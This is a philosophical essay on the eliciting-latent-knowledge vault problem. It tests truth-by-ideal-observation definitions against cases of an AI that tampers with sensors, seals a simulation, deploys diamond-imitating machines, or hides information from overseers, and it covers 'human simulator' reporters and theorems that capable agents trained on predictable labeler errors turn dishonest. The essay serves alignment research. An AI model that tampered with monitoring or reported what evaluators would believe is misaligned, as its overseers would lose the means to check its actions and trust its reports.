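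If a fake passes every test on the list, even success in the limit is impossible. The gemmologists would observe the same results from the fake as from a diamond, so any method would give the same answers for both and be wrong about one.

### Plantinga's argument that conditions are already ideal

In *How to Be an Anti-Realist* (1982), Alvin Plantinga attacked the attempt to define truth by ideal conditions. Wright gives the argument in a general form. Let $Q$ be "conditions for inquiry are ideal", let $B(P)$ be "inquirers believe P", and let $>$ be the counterfactual conditional. The definition under attack is

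$$P \text{ is true} \leftrightarrow (Q > B(P)),$$

which is supposed to hold necessarily and for every P, including $Q$ itself.

1. Imagine a case in which conditions are ideal but inquirers don't believe that they are, so $Q$ is true and $B(Q)$ is false.
2. Since $Q$ is true there, the definition requires $Q > B(Q)$ to be true there as well. But a counterfactual is false if its first half is true and its second half false. The case is therefore impossible.
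3. So, necessarily, if $Q$ is true, inquirers believe it. That is enough to make $Q > B(Q)$ true in the actual world.
4. By the definition, read from right to left with $Q$ in place of P, $Q$ is true.

The definition therefore implies that conditions are already ideal, which nobody believes. For example, if $Q$ is "gemmologists are examining the pedestal under good conditions", the definition implies that gemmologists are in the vault tonight.

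Wright doubts that Putnam's version avoids this problem by using different conditions for different statements. The best conditions for judging a stone need not be the best for judging whether gemmologists are present, but someone in a lit study with good eyesight and a clear head seems as well placed to judge that they are in that situation as to judge whether there is a chair.

He also shows that the argument proves too much. It seems right that the true statements are exactly those an omniscient being would believe. Put that into the same formula, and the argument proves that an omniscient being exists. Wright concludes that the formula has the wrong form, because it commits the conditional fallacy, and that the idea behind it may be sound. His repair is the kind of provisional equation he used for colour:

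$$Q > (P \text{ is true} \leftrightarrow B(P)).$$

This blocks step 4, and Wright argues that it still rules out a theory that is ideal but false, which was Putnam's target. But as with colour, it gives no standard for a night when nobody inspects the vault.

An owner could instead keep the original definition but apply it only to statements about the diamond. Plantinga's argument would then no longer work, because the statement it substitutes for P is about the gemmologists. The booby trap and the returning thief would still be problems, since an inspection can still change what is on the pedestal.

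### Evidence that does not last

More time lets inquirers find evidence, but evidence also disappears. Suppose the vault's recorder erases its footage after 30 days. Inquirers who start on day 2 can watch the theft, but those who start on day 31 never can, so their opinions may converge on the wrong answer. The limit of inquiry would then depend on when people began, even though where the diamond was at three does not depend on that.

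Peirce considered facts that people have forgotten for good, and replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any meaningful question would stay unsolved if investigation were carried far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. He also allowed that people might accept a falsehood until humanity dies out, in which case the truth is what some later race of inquirers would come to believe. But starlight was still arriving when chemists learned to analyse it, and the footage from day 1 is gone. Legg reports Christopher Hookway's view that Peirce stopped treating convergence as fate and came to treat it as a hope that guides inquiry. That hope is a good reason to keep searching on day 31, but the owner can't use it to work out which answer is correct.

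A better reply is to choose the best time to observe instead of the latest. Wright's example is the claim that Lizzie Borden, the defendant in a famous American murder case of 1892, killed her parents with an axe. The best situation for judging this claim may be the one a witness was in at the time, or the one Borden herself was in. Nobody can get into that situation now, but the standard does not require that anyone can.

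For the vault, the best observer would be someone watching the pedestal at three, before any evidence had decayed. An observer who had been there since two would also have seen the thief put the fake in place, which later tests of the stone might not reveal. But that observer would be in the room while the thief and the AI choose what to do, so the owner again has to decide whether they may react to the observer.

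### Experiments made after the theft

Owners can run new experiments, though they can't send anyone back to three o'clock. Paul Christiano considers such experiments in his analysis of proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. The owner believes that the diamond is safe and asks a second AI for an experiment that would show otherwise. The AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room.

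His first worry is that no such experiment exists. The owner can learn a result only through some sensor, and the first AI may have tampered with every sensor in a way that no sequence of actions can repair. Or it may have interfered with how the experiment is carried out, so that the owner sees something quite different from what was planned or is unable to look.

Running the experiment through the same cameras and motors that the AI depends on might prevent this, since ruining them would impair the AI too, but Christiano gives three reasons it might fail. The AI may have built other tools or copies of itself. It may hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a video that looks harmless to people. And it may sometimes have reason to tamper even when doing so would damage its own ability to act.

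His second worry is that the experiment itself may tamper with the vault. An AI rewarded for finding evidence of trouble could interfere with the cameras in an undisturbed vault and present the result as proof that something was already wrong. If it can do this in any vault, the result doesn't show whether there was a problem before the experiment. The owner could allow only experiments simple enough to understand, but those are less likely to expose a sophisticated manipulator.

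Exposing real tampering may take fewer steps than faking evidence of it. If so, the owner would be suspicious of any vault in which a short sequence of actions produces alarming evidence. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that can spend $10N + 100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo and reveal. The slightest tampering then takes about 100 steps, so faking the evidence in an untouched vault takes roughly that many.

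| Steps the AI spent tampering | Steps needed to reveal it | Steps needed to fake tampering in an untouched vault |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | About 100 |
| 1,100 | 100 | About 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 | About 100 |

With 200 steps of tampering, the test works well because revealing the truth takes much less time than inventing a falsehood (10 versus 100). At 1,100 steps, the two take equally long. Beyond that, the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than an honest one. This assumes that nobody can fake evidence as quickly in a vault whose sensors the AI already controls as in an honest vault.

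Giving the second AI more time doesn't help. If the owner allows it 50 steps, it can expose tampering that took up to 600. With 300 steps, it can expose tampering that took up to 3,100, but it can also produce the same alarming evidence when nothing has happened. In the gemmologists' endless list of tests, by contrast, failing a test proved that the stone was a fake.

The owner might do better to interrupt the AI halfway, when its preparations could still be visible. Christiano responds with an example of an AI that first fixes a mathematical fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them. An owner who interrupted it would find a disabled AI and no tampering. He claims that these failures are possible, not that they are likely, so an owner who only wants evidence can reasonably ask how often an AI would take such steps.

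### What a long inquiry does to the inquirers

Over years, the inquirers' evidence may get worse, and their own judgement may also change. Christiano and colleagues discuss changes in judgement for their chain of delegates, in which each day's version of a person chooses whom to trust the next day. They note that small errors at each step could send the whole process off course. If each daily choice had one chance in 10,000 of going irreparably wrong, about 69% of chains would still be sound after ten years. With one chance in 1,000, fewer than 3% would be. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, because people in ordinary life also make daily choices that affect who they become.

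A different danger is deliberate manipulation, such as a ten-second advertisement that persuades a viewer to value paperclips. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the versions of the viewer who saw different advertisements. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see, so all the resulting future selves look equally trustworthy. The AI predicts what each of those selves would conclude, and the viewer goes by the average.

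If only one of 1,000 possible advertisements leads to the paperclip conclusion, the other 999 selves outvote the manipulated one. When an outside attacker chooses the advertisement, the comparison must also include what the attacker might have done instead. The owner's AI then needs to reason about the attacker's options roughly as well as the attacker does, or at least predict in general terms what such an attacker's choices would lead to.

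The altered atmosphere case is a problem for this proposal because the rare result there is the right one. In most mixtures of air people would go mad, but too slowly for an outside observer to notice, so the average would mostly reflect the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Counting conclusions doesn't show whether a special condition is one that people need in order to think well or one that somebody arranged to mislead them.

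Christiano and colleagues therefore use the average only as a default, and their preference for the conditions people are adapted to can override it. An AI could also shield people from unfamiliar changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. They expect caution to be enough here because the problem with the air doesn't involve deliberate deception.

In effect, the owner would hold the air fixed and average over the advertisements. That seems sensible, but it is harder to decide which other influences to average over. Suppose there are 1,000 versions of the gemmologists, each version reads a different article, and only one article explains that moissanite can pass a thermal test for diamond. The version that reads it examines the stone again and correctly answers "fake", while the other 999 answer "diamond". Averaging would discard the answer of the only version that had learned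 something useful. To keep that answer, the owner has to know that the article taught the gemmologists something true and did not manipulate them.

The question about the diamond is easier than a question about the far future because answering it doesn't take years of reflection. A short T limits what can happen to the gemmologists during the inquiry. But an advertisement they watched five years before they arrived could still influence them, so O has to cover their history as well as their eyesight and beliefs.

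## Facts that no possible observation could reveal

Gemmologists with unlimited time and sound judgement could still miss a theft if no possible observation would reveal it. The observation standard bases every correct answer on what observers would conclude, so anyone who adopts it has to decide how to judge the claim "Someone took the diamond" in such a case. There are four possible verdicts, and each requires a different answer from the reporter.

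| Verdict | When someone would give it | What the reporter would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| False | Under the original definition, whenever observers would not conclude that someone took it | "No" |
| Neither true nor false | Under the repaired definition, when observers would reach no conclusion either way | "There is no correct answer" |
| Meaningless | On a verificationist view, when no possible observation bears on it | Nothing, as with "the Absolute is lazy" |
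| True but unknowable | On a realist view, when someone did take it | "Yes, but you will never be able to confirm it" |

In this debate, a realist thinks a statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out. The realist's reporter can answer "yes" only if the AI knows about the theft, and otherwise can only say how likely a theft is. Which verdict is plausible depends on what stops people from observing the fact.

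### Lost traces and a distant ship

Suppose a thief vaporised the diamond forty years ago and left an exact copy. The gas has dispersed, and the thief died without telling anyone. Gemmologists who examined the copy today would conclude that nobody took the diamond, so under both versions of the definition "someone took it" is false. If the building had since burned down with everything in it, they would reach no conclusion, and under the repaired definition neither "someone took it" nor "nobody took it" would be correct.

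Peirce thought that enough investigation would settle any meaningful question, but he also had a second response to secrets of this kind. He wrote that whether we call a stone on the dark ocean floor brilliant probably makes no difference, "remembering always that that stone may be fished up tomorrow". He took statements about gems on the sea bed to concern the arrangement of our language more than the meaning of our ideas. Nobody can fish up a vaporised diamond, so by this reasoning what we say about it would matter even less. But what the thief did to the diamond does not depend on how we choose to describe it today.

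*Counterfactual knowability revisited* (Schlöder, 2019) gives an everyday example that makes the realist verdict look like common sense. Schlöder imagines that he had muesli for breakfast. The bowl held an exact number of oats, but he ate them without counting, so nobody will ever know what it was. He could have counted them, just as someone could have watched the vault forty years ago, so a standard that places its observers at the best time can give the right answer. If the AI has no record of the theft either, its reporter will say that the diamond is probably the original, which is honest but misleading, like a referee passing on a linesman's mistake.

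Distance can also make a fact impossible to observe. *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an online essay, describes a photon sent towards the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Nobody can catch up with the photon, but the essay rejects the rule that whatever we can't see doesn't exist. *The Fabric of Real Things*, another essay, describes a spaceship crossing the cosmological horizon, beyond which the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from reaching us. The essay holds that the ship doesn't suddenly vanish, although nobody here can test this.

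If the thief escapes on such a ship, anyone can see that the pedestal is empty, but nobody on Earth can check whether the diamond still exists. Calling the question meaningless is implausible, because "the diamond is in the ship's safe" would then stop making sense when the ship crossed the horizon, even though the crew could still open the safe and look. If the standard allows observers to travel with the diamond, "it still exists" is correct. A reporter could give the same answer using its information about diamonds and safes.

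*The Fabric of Real Things* gives another example, the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No crew could go there to check, but the essay calls the claim "meaningful and false, rather than meaningless". The claim can also count as false under the observation standard, which depends on what observers would conclude, because physics gives them excellent reason to conclude that there was no cake. The same kind of inference is less safe in the vault, where someone may have deliberately hidden the evidence. Observers who see no sign of a theft infer that the diamond stayed where it was, and a careful thief relies on that inference.

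### Machines that imitate a diamond

The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that take a diamond apart and imitate it, defeating even tests that people have yet to run. The center offers them as a case in which no possible sensor would reveal what had happened. It adds that they are a problem only if the overseer can't notice anything suspicious in the actions that build them, so an overseer who understood the plan could still reject it before the machines existed.

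Once the machines are in place, the gemmologists are confident that nobody took the diamond, so "someone took it" is false under both versions of the definition. The repair for undecided cases doesn't apply, because the gemmologists have decided. To meet the standard, a reporter would have to give the same answer as the human simulator, "no, nobody took it", even though the predictor's state represents the machines dismantling the stone.

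Peirce might seem to support calling claims about such unobservable facts meaningless. He called it "senseless jargon" to say, as Catholic doctrine does, that communion wine becomes blood while keeping all the sensible qualities of wine. Someone could likewise say that a thing with every sensible quality of a diamond is a diamond, so the claim that it is really a collection of machines has no content.

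But Peirce's rule counts the effects a thing would have in any possible circumstances, however improbable. The machines presumably need power and instructions. If the power failed, the "diamond" might fall apart, and if the AI told the machines to leave, the pedestal would be bare, whereas a real diamond would stay intact and in place. The center also claims only that such machines could reproduce the results of "almost any experiment". By Peirce's rule, the machines therefore differ from a diamond even if nobody ever sees them fail. The realist verdict fits this case best, and the AI can report it because its predictor had to represent the machines to forecast what the cameras would show.

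### A sealed simulation and a reused variable

In another kind of plan, the AI permanently tampers with every sensor so that each one shows what it would have shown if the AI had done nothing. From then on, people and the predictor observe only a simulation, whatever happens to the real diamond.

A direct translator ought to handle this, because it reports what the predictor represents and ignores how things look. But the predictor may no longer represent the real diamond. Let $d_t$ be the position of the real diamond at time $t$ and $m_t$ the position of the diamond in the simulated footage. Until the sealing at time $\tau$, the footage depends on $d_t$, and afterwards it depends only on $m_t$. A thorough predictor would keep track of both. An economical one could use a single variable:

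$$x_t = d_t \text{ for } t < \tau, \qquad x_t = m_t \text{ for } t \geq \tau.$$

It loses no accuracy by doing this, because the real diamond will never affect the footage again. The reuse is also convenient, since the simulated diamond behaves exactly as the real one would have if the AI had done nothing. A direct translator that reads the diamond's position from $x_t$ is right on every ordinary night. After the sealing, it still translates $x_t$ correctly, but $x_t$ now refers to the simulated diamond, so the answer is "the diamond is in the vault" whether or not a thief has taken the real one.

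There is no particular reason to expect a predictor of this kind. But it would predict just as well as one with two variables and be slightly more efficient, so anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee can't dismiss it.

The owner could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. An honest reporter should answer "yes", because the predictor can safely reuse the variable only if it knows that the sealing is permanent. But suppose the AI instead builds a second AI that is more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the second AI will do, only that the cameras will keep showing an undisturbed vault. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict that he will win. This predictor may have no variable for tampering, so the owner would have to ask whether anyone has built an AI that *could* tamper. In both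 cases the owner can expose the plan by asking the right question, but nobody has shown that a fixed list of questions would expose every such plan.

One reply is that the reporter has still done its job, because ELK only requires it to report what the AI knows. That doesn't help the owner find the diamond. A more useful reply is that the reporter should have access to the planner's computation as well as the predictor's, because the planner's computation may contain the reason it chose the plan. This helps if the planner reasons about its plans. If it instead tries huge numbers of action sequences and keeps the one with the best-looking footage, there may be no reasoning for the reporter to find.

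"Someone took the diamond" can be true even if nobody sealed inside the simulation can find out. The owner put a real diamond on a real pedestal before the sealing, and someone outside could still walk up to it. By the observation standard, though, the theft didn't happen, because people inside would conclude that nobody took the diamond. A verificationist could say that questions about the world outside have lost their meaning. For people who had always lived in the simulation, "diamond" might refer to what they see there, but these people were sealed in after the owner had put the real one in place. With the economical predictor, an honest reporter can say at most that the cameras no longer show the real vault.

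### Fitch's argument

In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published another argument against the claim that people could discover every truth, one that doesn't rely on simulations or tiny machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports that an anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945. Sixty years later, researchers identified the referee as Alonzo Church, who also wrote the review that refuted Ayer's criterion of meaning.

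Let $p$ be "someone took the diamond". For any statement $q$, let $Kq$ mean that someone at some time knows that $q$, and let $\Diamond q$ mean that $q$ is possible. The claim under test is that people could know every truth, that is, for every statement $q$, if $q$ then $\Diamond Kq$.

1. Suppose that someone took the diamond and nobody ever knows it: $p \wedge \neg Kp$.
2. If people could know every truth, they could know this one: $\Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
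3. Imagine that somebody does know it: $K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
4. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them: $Kp \wedge K\neg Kp$.
5. Nobody can know something false, so the second half of line 4 gives $\neg Kp$. Together with the first half, this yields $Kp \wedge \neg Kp$, a contradiction.
6. Lines 3 to 5 used no facts about the vault, so the knowledge imagined in line 3 is impossible in any circumstances: $\neg\Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
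7. This contradicts line 2. If people could know every truth, line 1 must therefore be false: $\neg(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
8. In ordinary logic, line 7 means that if $p$ is true, someone at some time knows it. Since $p$ could be any statement, someone at some time knows every truth.

The conclusion is absurd, as the example of the uncounted oats shows. Fitch used the result to protect his definition of value, under which something is valuable to a person if there is some truth that would make them want that thing if they knew the truth. A truth that nobody can know would make this conditional trivial, so he limited the definition to truths that people can know. The encyclopedia describes this threat to the definition as a kind of conditional fallacy, the same mistake as in the example of the booby-trapped vault.

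The observation standard depends on what observers would conclude, which is weaker than what they would know, but it has the same problem. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on a night when nobody inspects the vault, and nobody ever finds out. The statement "Someone took the diamond, and nobody ever concludes that they did" is then true. For the standard to count it as correct, the gemmologists would have to conclude it, which would make its second half false. An owner may well want to ask this question, because undiscovered thefts are the kind a SmartVault is most likely to produce.

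### Replies that could help a definition

In *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, Edgington (2010) defends a reply she first gave in 1985, that someone can know about a situation without being in it. Schlöder retells her example of a comet that is breaking up and a probe with one chance to land on it. The probe fails, so nobody ever learns what the comet was made of. If the probe had landed, people would have known the comet's composition. They would also have known that if the probe had failed, the composition would have been the same and nobody would have discovered it. In the vault, gemmologists who find a bare pedestal can say, "If our car had broken down, the diamond would still have been gone, and nobody would have known."

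Williamson (1987), in *On knowledge of the unknowable*, argues that this approach does not generalise to all the cases it has to cover. In another paper from the same year, he raises a more basic objection about how these gemmologists could pick out our night. They can't use the word "actual", because when they use it, it refers to their own situation. Describing our night as one on which their car breaks down isn't enough either, because there are many such possible nights, and on some of them the diamond is safe. A description that fits only our night has to specify whether a theft took place, and then they know only that a night with a theft has a theft. Edgington answers that the two situations can share a history up to the event that separates them. Schlöder finds this too imprecise, since "the other outcome" of a die roll doesn't pick out any particular outcome.

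His repair is to consider only situations that differ from ours because somebody successfully carried out an inquiry. A person who had counted the oats could know that there would have been just as many if nobody had counted. This suits the observation standard well, because the standard is already about what an imagined inquiry would reveal. The repair also makes explicit that the gemmologists must judge the night as it was without them.

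Neil Tennant would restrict the claim that people could know every truth to what he calls Cartesian statements, those that someone could know without contradiction. This excludes Fitch's sentence. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Hand objected that the only reason for the restriction was to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often limit principles this way, and that Fitch's argument, which shows that logic alone makes some truths unknowable, leaves open the interesting question of whether the subject matter can also make a truth unknowable. The tiny machines are an example of this second kind of unknowability.

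Williamson tried to revive the paradox within Tennant's limits. Let $n$ be the number of books actually on his desk, and suppose again that $p$ is true and nobody ever knows it.

1. "$p$, and if anyone ever knows $p$, then $n$ is even" is true, because nobody ever knows $p$.
2. Knowing this statement seems to involve no contradiction, so by Tennant's principle someone could know it.
3. Anyone who knew it would know $p$, and $n$ would therefore be even. So $n$ could be even.
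4. A particular number can't be even in some circumstances and odd in others, so $n$ is even.
5. The same argument with "odd" shows that $n$ is odd.

Tennant answers that if $n$ is 13, nobody could consistently know a statement that implies that 13 is even, so the first statement was never Cartesian. If $n$ is even, the version with "odd" fails instead. This seems right to me, but Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno give another argument that is harder for a definition to avoid, because it uses both directions of "if and only if". If people could know that someone took the diamond, and whoever knows something knows that they know it, then people could also know that someone knows about the theft. The right-to-left direction of the definition then implies that someone does know, even if nobody ever looked. Plantinga's argument arose similarly, from applying a definition to a statement about the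 observers.

Michael Dummett's restriction deals with this better. He applied the principle only to basic statements and used logic to define the truth of the rest, so that "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true. "Someone took the diamond" is basic, so its truth depends on what possible observers would find, while the truth of Fitch's sentence depends on its two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dummett left it unclear whether "someone knows that $p$" is basic. It shouldn't be for the vault, where the owner would use the observer standard for statements about stones and pedestals and settle who knows what in some other way.

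The intuitionist reply changes the logic. Intuitionists don't accept that a statement is true merely because its denial leads to contradiction. Williamson pointed out in 1982 that this blocks line 8. From line 7 an intuitionist can conclude only that if $p$ is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. But intuitionists must also accept that if nobody ever knows that someone took the diamond, then nobody took it. If someone had taken it without anyone ever knowing, line 1 would be true, and line 7 rules that out.

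An intuitionist may welcome this consequence for mathematics, if mathematical truth depends on what people can prove. Dummett later accepted such consequences for his view as a whole. They are unacceptable for the vault, because a thief who made sure that nobody ever found out would not count as having stolen the diamond. A reporter that followed this rule would therefore report no theft whenever the thief had hidden it completely.

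The best definition would therefore use Dummett's restriction and Schlöder's account of which inquiries count. Neither helps in the case of the tiny machines, because "someone took the diamond" is as basic as a statement about the vault can be, and no inquiry would let anyone know it.

### Dummett's challenge

Calling the gemmologists wrong about the tiny machines assumes that a theft can take place even if no person could ever tell. Dummett questioned our right to assume this in essays such as *Truth* (1959) and *What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976). A person shows that they understand "the diamond is on the pedestal" by how they use it, such as by accepting it when they see the stone and rejecting it when they find the pedestal bare. They learned the sentence from others who used it the same way. If nobody could ever recognise that a sentence was true, nobody could have taught it by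 pointing to a case where it was true. It is also hard to say what a speaker could do to show that they know the condition under which it would be true.

The realist answers that we can understand a theft nobody will ever discover by combining words we learned from cases we could observe, much as we understand the cake in the Sun without having seen one there. We learn "diamond" from diamonds we can see, "machine" from machines, "take" from watching others take things, and "nobody noticed" from cases where somebody found out later. We also show that we understand such a theft by what we infer from it, for example that the owner can no longer sell the original stone.

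Dummett can reply that this answer takes for granted what the parts mean. If, in learning "the diamond is there", people only learned to recognise diamonds in favourable conditions, combining the phrase with other words won't extend that ability to conditions where nobody could recognise one. The same uncertainty applies to the reporter. In every easy case, the owner's use of the sentence fits both "the diamond is there" and "observers would conclude that it is there", so the easy cases alone don't determine which the owner meant.

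The realist seems to have the stronger argument about the vault. A clumsy thief and a careful one can do exactly the same thing to the diamond and differ only in what they do to the evidence afterwards. People easily understand the clumsy theft, and it would be strange if they couldn't understand the careful one just because the thief removed more of the evidence. The realist's answer is weaker for words that have no open cases, because people then have nothing familiar to combine.

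### Observable effects that someone has faked

Christiano and colleagues avoid having to settle this dispute by limiting which questions count against a training method. Another sign of a clear failure is that the question is about something with observable effects that people roughly understand, even if other things may also affect what they observe. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people cannot even ask about.

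They also have a practical reason to leave hard cases aside. They argue that if people can no longer say clearly whether someone is alive and well, something has already gone wrong. Likewise, an owner can reject any plan after which "is the diamond there?" has no clear answer, without deciding whether the claim that it is there would be meaningless or just neither true nor false.

The tiny machines challenge the requirement of observable effects. The concept is clear, since people know what a diamond is and what dismantling one would mean. They also know the usual effects of a missing diamond, such as a bare pedestal and a scale that reads zero. But on this night the theft has none of those effects, because the machines have faked the effects of a diamond's presence.

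If the requirement applies to each event separately, the theft doesn't meet it, and a reporter that answers "the diamond is there" hasn't clearly failed. The reporter would then not have to mention a deception that was thorough enough. It makes more sense to apply the requirement to kinds of events. Missing diamonds usually have effects that people understand, so the question is still fair, and the correct answer is that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues probably intend this reading, since they want the AI to report tampering that people can't detect. It is also the realist's answer to Dummett, because the word means the same thing in hidden cases as in open ones.

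This makes the question fair, but it gives people no observation to check the answer against. Outside an invented example, they have to rely on what the AI represents. Another sign that Christiano and colleagues list is that some feature of the AI's computation should reliably correlate with the fact and help the AI predict well. The tiny machines presumably have such a feature, because the predictor can't predict the results of the tests without representing what produces them. In the sealed simulation, the economical predictor's $x_t$ stops correlating with the real diamond at the moment of sealing. A reporter that answers "the diamond is there" has withheld something in the vault with the tiny machines but not in the sealed one, although people would see the same diamond in both.

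## Whether training on the standard yields a better human simulator

The owner might try training the reporter on labels from the counterfactual observation standard to stop it from withholding a theft that the predictor represents. But a human simulator may also match those labels by predicting what the better look will show.

### Predicting the held-out sensors

Suppose the owner hides a microphone in the vault. The predictor never has to forecast its recordings, but the labelers listen to them for each training night. One night a thief tapes a photograph over the camera lens and the microphone picks up his footsteps, so the labelers write "no". A reporter that simulates a person who has seen only the footage answers "yes" and loses points.

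Paul Christiano's worry is that training will then produce a human simulator that forecasts the microphone too. John Maxwell, in his comments on Christiano's analysis, wrote this as a formula. Let $A$ be the AI's actions, $S_1$ the readings of the known sensor and $S_2$ those of the held-out one. Let $H_1(A, S_1)$ be what a person would conclude without the held-out sensor, and $H_2(A, S_1, S_2)$ what they would conclude with it. Let $P_{S_2}(A, S_1)$ be a forecast of the held-out readings from everything else. The improved simulator is

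$$H_1'(A, S_1) = H_2(A, S_1, P_{S_2}(A, S_1)).$$

$H_1'$ takes the same inputs as $H_1$ but simulates a better-informed person. Under the observation standard, the correct answer is $H(v_0, a, v_1, w)$, where $w$ is the extra evidence. $H_1'$ uses the same formula but replaces $w$ with a forecast. The better the forecast, the more closely $H_1'$ matches the standard's correct answer.

| Night | $H_1$ | $H_1'$ | Direct translator | Label |
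|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera films the theft | "No" | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Photograph over the lens, audible footsteps | "Yes" | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Photograph over the lens, thief in felt slippers | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

On the second night, the microphone recording shows that $H_1$'s answer is wrong. On the third, the microphone records nothing unusual, so the labelers give the wrong answer, and $H_1'$ scores better than the direct translator because it gives the same wrong answer. If the owner keeps nights like the third out of the training data, $H_1'$ and the direct translator score the same.

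Christiano thinks predicting every sensor need not take much more computation than predicting one. The AI might notice the microphone, or guess from the owner's past behavior where they would hide one. If it is unsure, it can predict what a microphone there would record and simulate playing the recording to a person. If the owner selects plans that get a "yes" from $H_1'$, the search will favor plans that produce misleading recordings from both the microphone and the camera.

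Maxwell first replies that the owner controls the data. An AI that learned only from nights before the owner installed the microphone, and has no information about the owner's past actions, is unlikely to plan around that microphone. He also proposes training a function $F_2(A, S_1, S_2)$ on nights when only the microphone reveals the theft, so that it learns to rely on $S_2$ over everything else. When judging plans, the owner would then always give $F_2$ the same recording of a quiet room in place of $S_2$. No plan could gain by fooling the microphone, because $F_2$ would not receive the microphone's actual recording.

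Maxwell calls the idea half-baked, and its weak point seems to be that the owner gives the reporter false evidence. If the reporter has learned to rely on the microphone over the camera, silence every night is good evidence that nobody walked in, so the reporter may answer "yes" even when the footage shows the thief.

### Better observers, better simulators

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar contest in which the labelers improve instead of the sensors. First, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool coworkers who are watching, and then labels what happened that night. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer contradicts the operator's label.

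But the observer could have followed the operator's plan if someone had explained it. A better simulator does the best inference it can within the human model of the world, as if a person had checked all 100 weaknesses. It finds weakness number 9 and so matches the label. When it misses one of the operator's tricks, the predictor has missed it too, so the direct translator does no better. The simulator fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

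The next remedy is to have AI assistants teach people such facts. The operator can then stage tampering that uses them, and the best inference in the old human model gives wrong answers on those nights. Training then favors a simulator that reasons in the best model people could reach with AI help. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest, and still see a gap. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, while people and their assistants make changes they understand. The two methods may not reach the same knowledge for the same effort. For example, training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. If people can use only a little more computation than it took to train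 the predictor, they may never learn the fact that the AI exploits.

People could instead search directly for the change to their own model that most improves their predictions, which Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization. If that worked, people could label nights that the previous simulator gets wrong. The obstacle is ontology mismatch, because the model that predicts best may contain no diamonds. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

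The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the 197 entries to its contest, describes a group of proposals very close to the observation standard. They use a sequence of observers who investigate more and more carefully and eventually reach the truth, where $H(n)$ is the $n$th observer's verdict. The owner trains the reporter on $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hopes it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter may instead learn $H(M)$ for some fixed $M$ beyond $N$, and the $M$th observer may still miss some kinds of tampering. If $H(M)$ is simpler and faster to compute than direct translation, nothing in the training favors direct translation.

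The owner could attach the number $n$ to each label and keep the early observers' mistakes, so that no single $H(M)$ would fit all the labels. The reporter would then have to learn how verdicts depend on $n$, but the simplest way to do that is probably to model how people produced the labels. If a question includes an $n$ that nobody could have used, such a reporter may treat it as a typing error, much as Christiano's predictor might when given the description of a camera that nobody installed.

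### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of this worry. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate kinds of node stand for chance events, an agent's decisions and the score it receives in training. For the vault, the diagram might have five nodes:

- $Y$: whether the diamond is on the pedestal
- $M$: what the sensors show
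- $D$: the reporter's answer
- $E$: the evaluator's best guess at the right answer
- $U$: the score, which is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise

Arrows run from $Y$ to $M$, from $M$ to both $D$ and $E$, and from $D$ and $E$ to $U$. On an easy night, an arrow also runs from $Y$ to $E$, because the evaluator can see the diamond directly. On a hard night, that arrow is missing and the evaluator has to infer $Y$ from the sensors. The truth affects the score only through the evaluator. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess, so the human simulator is one example. Adding a microphone gives the evaluator more evidence, but the score still depends on the evaluator's guess.

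A mistake in the training feedback is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer would differ from its best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that achieves the best possible expected score, is dishonest. This follows because the score rewards agreement with the evaluator, so where the evaluator's answer and the truth predictably differ, the best policy is to give the evaluator's answer.

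Suppose the labelers are right on 999 nights in 1,000. If their one error is a random slip, the reporter can't predict it, so the truth remains its best guess at every label. But if the error comes on the one night when a mirror makes the pedestal look occupied, and the reporter can detect the mirror, it has to answer "yes" on mirror nights to get the best score. The labels are 99.9% accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the reporter can predict the errors. An agent counts as honest only if it is honest about every question, so answering this way on mirror nights makes it dishonest, even if it answers truthfully on all the others.

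Theorem 5.2 assumes perfect feedback during training. Suppose the evaluator never errs on the training nights but would err on some other kind of night.

1. On the training nights, "report the likeliest truth" and "report what the evaluator will say" reward exactly the same answers.
2. An agent that follows the second rule everywhere therefore gets a perfect training score.
3. On the other kind of night, that agent repeats the evaluator's mistake.
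4. So a training strategy that is indifferent between agents with perfect scores may produce this one.

Better sensors can remove the errors from the labels, in which case the second theorem applies to the owner instead of the first. The owner would avoid the second theorem too only if the evaluator were right on every possible night, including nights not used for training.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

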